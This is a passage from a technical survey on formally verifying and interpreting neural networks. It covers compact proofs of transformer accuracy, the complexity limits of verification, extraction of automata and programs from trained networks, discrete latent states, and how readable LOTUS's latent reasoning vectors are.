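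An explanation of how an ordinary trained transformer works can replace some of the testing. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head, no feed-forward layer and, based on the dimensions given, 8,320 weights. On average, the networks are right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs, so it is generally impossible to prove that they are always right. The researchers instead proved lower bounds on their accuracy.

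The networks attend more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to. Increasing a number by one multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. A proof that uses this explanation can check far fewer cases.

Suppose the input is 3, 50, 17, 20. The output depends on a weighted average of the values at the four positions, so 3 and 17 affect it independently. If the network is correct on every relevant arrangement of 3 with 50 and 20, and on every relevant arrangement of 17 with 50 and 20, then it is also correct when 3 and 17 appear together. The proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

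More detailed explanations shorten the proof further but weaken the bound.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

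The bounds weaken because a worst-case proof has to assume that the errors from all unexplained parts of the network add up. In practice, small irregularities in different matrices mostly cancel out. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, which would be a serious obstacle for networks with many layers.

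*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats these proofs as a way to grade explanations, since a better explanation allows a shorter proof or a stronger guarantee. Researchers later extended the method to transformers trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock) and on more general group operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the main obstacle to using the method on larger models is that people have to write the proofs by hand. The paper explores using a crosscoder, a second network trained to break a model's activations into simpler features, to help construct the proofs.

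Other recent work proves narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a circuit (a selected part of a transformer) makes the same decisions as a reference program on a stated set of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies to pretrained transformers, but its guarantees hold only for small changes to a particular input. For instance, it can prove that an attention head keeps tracking a repeated word under such changes.

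There is no agreed record for the largest trained network with a proof covering every input, partly because the proofs guarantee different things. The clearest example among ordinary trained transformers is still about the size of Gross and colleagues' network, which has 8,320 weights. The largest network in *Spec2Weights* has 194,618 weights, but a language model wrote it and nearly all of the weights are zero. No comparable proof exists for a trained language model, which has billions of weights.

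### Why there is no general verifier

Complexity theory explains part of this gap. Bournez and colleagues showed that no algorithm can check every looped network that may run without limit, even if the networks are only four neurons wide. For a limited number of passes, they ask whether any starting state in one region can lead to a state in another, such as a set of wrong answers. How hard this question is to answer depends on the limit.

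- If the limit is about as large as the description of the problem, the question is NP-complete. A suitable run is easy to confirm once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.
- If the limit is a number written in binary, a few dozen digits can stand for billions of passes. The question is then NEXP-complete, so any method must take exponential time in the worst case.

According to *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024), the unlimited problem remains undecidable even for a ReLU network with whole-number weights, one hidden layer and a single starting state.

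Transformers have similar limits even without a loop. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given transformer produce a certain output. For idealised transformers with unlimited precision, no algorithm can solve this problem in every case. With fixed precision, the problem is solvable in some settings but can still take exponential time.

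*Verifying Quantized Graph Neural Networks is PSPACE-complete* (Sälzer, Schwarzentruber and Troquard, 2025) shows that verifying graph networks with fixed precision needs only a moderate amount of memory. It probably takes exponential time in the worst case, though. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) indicates that verification is even harder when the network has a readout, which combines information from the whole graph.

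Despite these worst-case results, a designer can still choose a network simple enough to verify easily, though training does not select for this simplicity. The shortest-path network, for example, is a loop that works on graphs of any size, and its proof takes two seconds.

Even a successful proof may describe a different calculation from the one a user's machine performs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite several studies in which rounding errors led verifiers that assumed exact arithmetic to wrong results. One study traced the problem to the order of operations. Language models usually run in 16-bit formats, and these formats caused the occasional wrong carries in Sah's added circuits. If all sums used the common bfloat16 format, the float-safety argument would hold only for totals up to 256 grid units, instead of 16.8 million.

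Nobody can write a specification for most of what language models do. The same problem arises with handwritten digits. People recognise a 9 easily, but they cannot state a rule that covers every one. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write networks that recognise handwritten digits, and these were right 49.6% of the time on average. A trained network of the same design reached 96.7%.

A compact proof needs only a set of inputs with correct labels, so in principle it could guarantee how well a language model predicts a given collection of text. It would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless, because nobody has a formal definition of either. Proofs are more realistic for tasks with exact rules, such as arithmetic or checking whether brackets match.

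## Turning latent state back into explicit symbols

Unlike the state of a written network, the state of a trained one usually has no known meaning. Regrounding means translating or retraining a network so that explicit symbols again hold its state. Researchers have extracted programs from trained networks and designed networks whose state stays discrete during training. They have also trained networks so that their latent states match written steps, which makes the states easier to read but leaves them latent.

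| Route | What holds the state during a run | What a proof can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction after training | The variables of the extracted program | The program, and also the network if someone proves that the two agree |
| Discretisation during training | Symbols from a fixed set inside the network | The network itself, if each step depends on only a few symbols |
| Supervised decoding | Vectors of real numbers | Nothing so far, since decoding only gives a better reading |

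### Extracting an automaton by queries and counterexamples

A finite automaton is one of the simplest programs with a state. It has a fixed list of states, a rule that gives the next state for each input symbol, and an "accept" or "reject" label on each state. Parity needs two states, "even" and "odd".

In 1987, Angluin published an algorithm that learns an unknown automaton from two types of query. A membership query asks whether the automaton accepts a given string. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, requests a string on which it fails (a counterexample). *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) used a trained recurrent network to answer both types of query.

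Suppose the network accepts strings with an even number of ones. Five membership queries are enough to propose an automaton.

| String | Network's answer | Provisional conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | accept | The start state is "even" |
| 0 | accept | A 0 leads from "even" to "even" |
| 1 | reject | A 1 leads from "even" to a new state, "odd" |
| 10 | reject | A 0 leads from "odd" to "odd" |
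| 11 | accept | A 1 leads from "odd" to "even" |

The equivalence query is harder, because there are infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a rough map that divides the network's latent states into regions. At first the map has a single region. The empty string and the string 1 both lead there, but the automaton assigns them to different states, so either the automaton or the map must be wrong. Running both strings through the network shows that the automaton is right, so the method splits the region into positive and negative values of h, the number that stores the parity. If the automaton had been wrong, the string it misclassified would have served as a counterexample. After the split, the map and the automaton agree and the search ends.

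Every counterexample is genuine, because the method checks it on the network. But Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the map and the automaton does not prove that the network is equivalent to either. The search explores each region from a single latent state, so in this example it never runs a string longer than two digits. The parity network without snapping would pass the search, even though it can give the wrong answer after 11 ones.

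The method worked well on small languages. It extracted the correct automaton in under two seconds from each of seven networks trained on the Tomita grammars, a standard set of test languages. It recovered exactly the intended language from 36 of 54 networks trained on randomly generated languages. An older method, which divides every dimension of the latent state into intervals, often produced more than 60,000 states and did not finish within 1,000 seconds.

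Extraction also exposed errors that ordinary tests had missed. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training and 2,000 test examples, but within seconds the method found that it also wrongly accepted "25.net". The proposed automaton then grew to 134 states, but its accuracy on the training examples was close to random, and the search ran out of time. The researchers suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to reproduce.

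No finite automaton can recognize some languages. Checking whether brackets balance, for example, requires remembering how many are open, and each further level of nesting needs another state. For a network trained on this task, each counterexample extended the automaton by one level, up to eight, until the method found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted.

### Recovering code from a discrete transformer

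Ordinary transformers are hard to translate into code because they store many features in overlapping directions of the same vector. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore changes the architecture before training. Its Discrete Transformer keeps a list of separate numbers at each position, and every module adds its result to the list without overwriting anything. An attention head can only copy a number from one position to another. Each small feed-forward module reads two numbers and computes a third. Training starts with soft mixtures of possible connections and gradually narrows each mixture to a single connection.

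Extraction then proceeds in four steps.

1. For each attention head, the researchers test whether it usually copies from a fixed distance back, or copies the largest or smallest value in a recent window.
2. For each feed-forward module, they record inputs and outputs and search for a short formula that fits them.
3. They start from the output and trace back which results it depends on, dropping those with very small weights.
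4. They write the remaining parts as Python code and simplify the formulas.

One task was to output the parity of the latest digit x and the previous digit y. The extracted program computes

v = 3.57·(x − 0.41)·(y − 0.41) − 0.61

output = −0.56·v + 0.17·x + 0.17·y

This expands to something very close to x + y − 2xy, which is 1 if exactly one digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. The printed coefficients give outputs of about 0.01 for two zeros, 1.00 for different digits and −0.01 for two ones.

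| Type of task | Number of tasks | Extracted programs with a test accuracy of 1.00 | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear arithmetic | 8 | 6 | "div_3" (0.67), "magnetic" (0.02) |
| Non-linear rules | 16 | 14 | Balanced brackets (0.98), binary addition (0.99) |
| Continuous quantities | 5 | Accuracy not applicable | Typical errors between 0.0000004 and 0.009 |

MIPS, an earlier method for recurrent networks, solved 21 of the 24 whole-number tasks, one more than the new method, but could not handle continuous quantities. The researchers left out tasks whose rules their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes. In tasks that need a running state, such as the parity of a whole sequence, the network can read its own earlier outputs, so part of the state is already explicit.

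Zhang and colleagues test for equivalence rather than prove it. They round the program's outputs to the nearest whole number and compare them with the correct answers on test sequences of ten entries each. A head passes its test if it follows the proposed pattern in a large enough share of cases, so it might still behave differently in rare ones.

Stronger conclusions are possible for the two-digit parity task. The program handles only four possible pairs of digits, and checking them all proves it correct for sequences of any length. There are only 1,024 binary sequences of ten digits, so running the network on all of them would show whether it agrees with the program at that length. The million training examples must have included nearly all of these sequences, so the reported test provides little evidence of how the network handles new inputs.

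The search for formulas becomes harder as modules read more numbers. Modules needed three inputs to learn the parity of the last three digits, but on two tasks that needed only two inputs, allowing four made the extracted formulas less accurate. Tasks in which information has to travel through the whole sequence may also need more layers as the sequence grows.

### An extraction that ends in a proof

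In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) go further and prove that the extracted formula matches the network. Their networks learn relations such as "has a father" in family trees or "reachable within four edges" in graphs. The extractor divides all possible inputs into a finite number of cases and, for each case, calculates a range that must contain the network's output.

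One network, trained to decide whether a person has a father, outputs a value between −8.4355 and −8.4354 if the person has no father in the data, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 otherwise. A negative output means "no" and a positive one "yes", so the network computes "there is a y who is the father of x". A second check proves that this formula is equivalent to the specification. The result holds for family trees of any finite size, although the training examples had only 10 to 40 people.

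The proof succeeded for 74 of 100 networks on the main tasks and 22 of 40 on auxiliary ones. For the relation "is a sister of", six of ten networks made no errors on held-out data, but the proof succeeded for only one. Of the other nine attempts, six ended without a verdict and three produced a counterexample.

The method needs a known specification, which the checker uses to decide whether to accept a network or continue training. The networks are small, with at most 12 hidden units in the shared circuit. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they do not rule out rounding errors on a real machine, though the gap between −8 and 15 leaves a large margin for them in this example.

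### How gradients pass through a rounding step

Rounding is a problem for gradient descent because its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as *High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Quantized Models with Straight-Through Estimator* (2025) explains. Choosing a single memory row causes the same problem, which the Neural Turing Machine avoided with soft addressing.

The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator. The network rounds normally when it computes its output, but the gradient calculation treats rounding as if it left its input unchanged. Suppose a value of 0.37 rounds to 0.4, the correct output is 0.7, and the error is the squared difference. The true gradient is zero, but the estimator uses 2 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value rises to 0.43 and then to 0.49, which rounds to 0.5, so the output moves closer to 0.7.

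*Automated Numerical Stability Analysis of Deep Learning Operators* (2026) calls the estimator a biased surrogate and warns that it does not certify the resulting gradient as correct. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the version for choosing between categories, which picks one category in the forward pass and uses the derivative of the softmax probabilities in the backward pass.

Another method, Gumbel-Softmax, replaces the discrete choice with a weighted mix of the options during training. It adds random noise to each option's score, divides the result by a temperature and applies softmax to get the weights. Without the noise, two options with scores of 2 and 1 get weights of 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3, while at 0.01 the first gets almost 100%. Training starts with a high temperature and lowers it until the choices are almost discrete.

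An inaccurate gradient may prevent training from finding a good network, but it does not weaken a later proof, because the proof depends only on the final weights.

### Discrete states that allow a complete check

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used Gumbel-Softmax in the graph networks whose learned algorithms they proved correct. After every step, the network gives each node a score for every allowed state. When the trained network runs, it keeps only the highest-scoring state. Each node also attends to exactly one neighbour, so its new state depends on only a few symbols.

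Breadth-first search, which explores a graph outwards from a starting node, can work with two node states and two edge states. Leaving out the edges, a checker has to test four cases:

| Node's state | State of the neighbour it attends to | Correct new state |
|---|---|---|
| not reached | not reached | not reached |
| not reached | reached | reached |
| reached | not reached | reached |
| reached | reached | reached |

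A graph with 1,600 nodes has 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations of these states, but the same four cases cover every node at every step.

The checker also has to show that attention selects the right neighbour. Rounding quantities such as edge lengths and distances to a few states would lose information, so the researchers keep them separate from the states. These numbers only decide between neighbours whose states have equal priority, and the network can only keep them unchanged, increase them by one, or move and add them. For every pair of states, the researchers checked that having the best number, such as the shortest distance, raises a neighbour's attention score.

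The table gives results for graphs of 1,600 nodes, 100 times as many as in the largest training graphs. It also includes results for an earlier design, the Pointer Graph Network, for comparison.

| Task | Earlier design: nodes correct | Earlier design: graphs entirely correct | Discrete network: graphs entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Depth-first search | 23.1% | 0% | 100% |
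| Shortest paths | 84.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Minimum spanning tree | 66.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Maximal independent set | 98.9% | 5.2% | 100% |

Without discretisation, but with the rest of the design unchanged, the network did no better than the earlier designs on any task. Discretisation was therefore essential, although the separate treatment of numbers and training on execution traces also contributed.

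Like Neural Programmer-Interpreters, these networks need traces of a known algorithm. None of the networks trained on breadth-first search without traces achieved a perfect validation score. The best ones used their k states to number the first k layers of nodes around the start, a method that fails for nodes farther away. This fault was easy to identify because the states are discrete.

The proof also does not cover when to stop, since the original algorithm determines the number of steps from outside the network.

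### Rounding each result as it enters a register

Silva applies discretisation to a small processor in *A Symbolic Neural CPU*. Each instruction names an operation, two source registers and a destination register. A trained router chooses one of eight fixed operations. The system then writes the result to the destination register and leaves the others unchanged. A checker can therefore see which operation the router chose and how every register changed.

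The registers hold numbers between 0 and 1. In the 8-bit version, the system rounds each result to the nearest multiple of 1/255 before writing it. For example, 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is 122.4/255, so the system writes 122/255 ≈ 0.4784.

Without rounding, the network reproduced the reference processor exactly on the main benchmark. With rounding, it still chose the right operations in programs of up to 1,000 instructions, after training on programs of 10 to 60. Its numbers drifted from those of a reference that did not round, but the difference disappeared when the reference rounded in the same way, so the drift came from the lower precision.

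The fixed operations already calculated correctly, so rounding did not improve accuracy here as it did in the graph networks. It also offers less protection than snapping does in the parity example, where the correct value is always +1 or −1, far from the threshold. Here, a correct result can fall anywhere between two grid points, so an error of 0.0004 in the product above could have changed the stored value from 122/255 to 123/255.

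Silva does not use a straight-through estimator for the rounding. Some networks first train for a few epochs without rounding. Training also compares the router's choice directly with the correct operation, which provides a gradient that bypasses the rounded result.

The network's task is easy because the instruction given to the router already names the operation. Two of the operations, AND and MUL, also do the same calculation. The network showed clear limits in tests where Silva hid the operation and it had to infer the operation from changes in the registers. Silva's evidence consists of comparisons between execution traces. A proof may be feasible for the visible instructions, because every number that enters the router has a known range. A solver could try to show that the router chooses the named operation for every value in those ranges.

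### Codebooks: symbols without assigned meanings

A codebook, which is a learned list of vectors, does not require a known algorithm. The network has to represent its choices by selecting entries from the list. Training determines what each entry does, so a reader has to work out the meanings afterwards.

Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, trained such a network on examples of inputs and outputs. One part reads the examples and writes a program made of codebook entries, and another part executes the program one entry at a time. After training on sequences shifted left by one to five places, the network wrote these programs:

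| Shift | Program |
|---|---|
| 1 | 231 |
| 2 | 231, 231 |
| 3 | 231, 231, 231 |
| 4 | 231, 476, 231 |
| 5 | 231, 476, 476 |
| 8 (not in training) | 231, 231, 231, 231, 476, 476 |

All six programs make sense if entry 231 shifts the sequence by one place and entry 476 by two.

After each entry, the executor also decodes its state into probabilities for the output symbols and builds the next state from these probabilities alone. On shifts of six to ten places, the system was right 99% of the time when it improved its program by gradient search, and 0% of the time when it used its first attempt. A comparison model with discrete codes but no step-by-step execution reached at most 2%, so discrete symbols are not enough by themselves.

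Macfarlane and colleagues run the final program with the soft mixture of entries found by the search, because choosing a single entry at each position could change the result. The printed program is therefore not exactly what the network executes, so a proof about it would not automatically apply to the run.

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, use a codebook for operations on images. Their network sees an image before and after a change and infers a sequence of operations that explains it, without any example programs. Because only the final image has to be right, the states in between could be meaningless. The researchers prevent this with an additional term in the training objective:

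loss = Σ |s_k − E(D(s_k))|²

Here s_k is the state after k operations, D decodes it into an image, and E encodes that image as a state again. Suppose a square should move left and then down. If the state after the first move represents a clear image of the square on the left, decoding and re-encoding should leave it almost unchanged, but if it represents a blurry mixture, they will probably change it. Training penalises the difference. Gradients are computed with the re-encoded state held fixed, so this term adjusts the operations.

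A reader can then view every intermediate state as an image. But the penalty only makes the difference small, and the remaining difference could carry information that the image does not show. The states also remain continuous, so a checker cannot list them as it can in the graph networks.

### LOTUS: latent states trained to match written steps

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, June 2026) introduces LOTUS, which applies supervised decoding to language models. LOTUS starts from a model that can solve mathematics problems by writing out its steps, and replaces those steps with six blocks of 25 latent vectors between the question and the answer. The whole model runs six times in a loop, updating all 150 vectors at once on each pass.

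Training aligns each block with one step of a written solution. If the first step is "3 × 8 = 24", the model's output layer should decode the first vector of the first block as the step's first token, the second vector as the second token, and so on. Training also rewards the correct final answer. In use, the model generates the answer from the latent vectors without decoding the steps.

The table compares LOTUS with written reasoning in a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2. GSM8K is the set of school mathematics problems also used to test Huginn and Ouro.

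| Measure | LOTUS | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, trained on short formulas | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| Average on three other sets of problems | 63.9% | 62.1% |
| Reasoning time per problem | 133 ms | 339 ms |
| Total time per problem | 181 ms | 384 ms |
| GSM8K, trained on full sentences | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| Reasoning time per problem, full sentences | 141 ms | 964 ms |

The same model scored 38.3% on GSM8K when trained to answer without any reasoning. LOTUS therefore keeps nearly all the benefit of written reasoning, while its reasoning phase takes only 15% to 40% as long. It saves the most time on long solutions, because it needs the same six passes however many words a solution contains. It still needs written solutions for training. Its six blocks cover the steps of about 99% of GSM8K problems.

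When Fan and colleagues decoded the final latent vectors, the correct token ranked first for 70.9% of the tokens in the reference solutions and in the top five for 85.8%. However, even if a state is readable, the model might not use it to find its answer. Comparing different versions of the training shows that readability and accuracy don't always improve together.

| What training rewards | GSM8K accuracy | Reference tokens ranked first in a direct readout |
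|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 63.3% | 9.4% |
| The answer, and steps written by a separate decoder | 69.9% | 12.4% |
| The answer, and steps read through the output layer (LOTUS) | 70.0% | 70.9% |

The version with a separate decoder was as accurate as LOTUS, although a direct readout recovered few of its steps. Its own decoder, trained to translate the vectors, recovered 64.5% of the tokens, so the vectors held much of the same information in a form that the direct readout could not decode. A clear readout therefore depends largely on how the developers trained the model, and an unclear one does not show that the model skipped the steps.

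The latent vectors also contain more than one line of reasoning. Fan and colleagues compared reference solutions with other valid solutions to the same problems. Of the intermediate numbers that appeared only in the alternative solutions, 64% were among the top five decoded tokens at some position. A transcript of only the most likely token at each position would omit most of these numbers. It could also combine steps from different solutions, because the readout decodes each position separately.

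These analyses read the vectors without changing them. Swapping out the vectors that represent an intermediate result, such as 24, would show whether the answer depends on them, as in the experiments on trained loops.

By the measure of opaque serial depth, LOTUS is less transparent than written reasoning, because it completes all six passes without writing a token.

A stricter design would replace every latent vector with its most likely token before the model generates the answer, much as Macfarlane and colleagues' executor rebuilds its state from output symbols. The model would then pass exactly these decoded steps to the answer stage. Accuracy would probably fall, because the model would lose the information about alternative solutions. A calculator could check each written calculation, but not whether the calculations answer the question.
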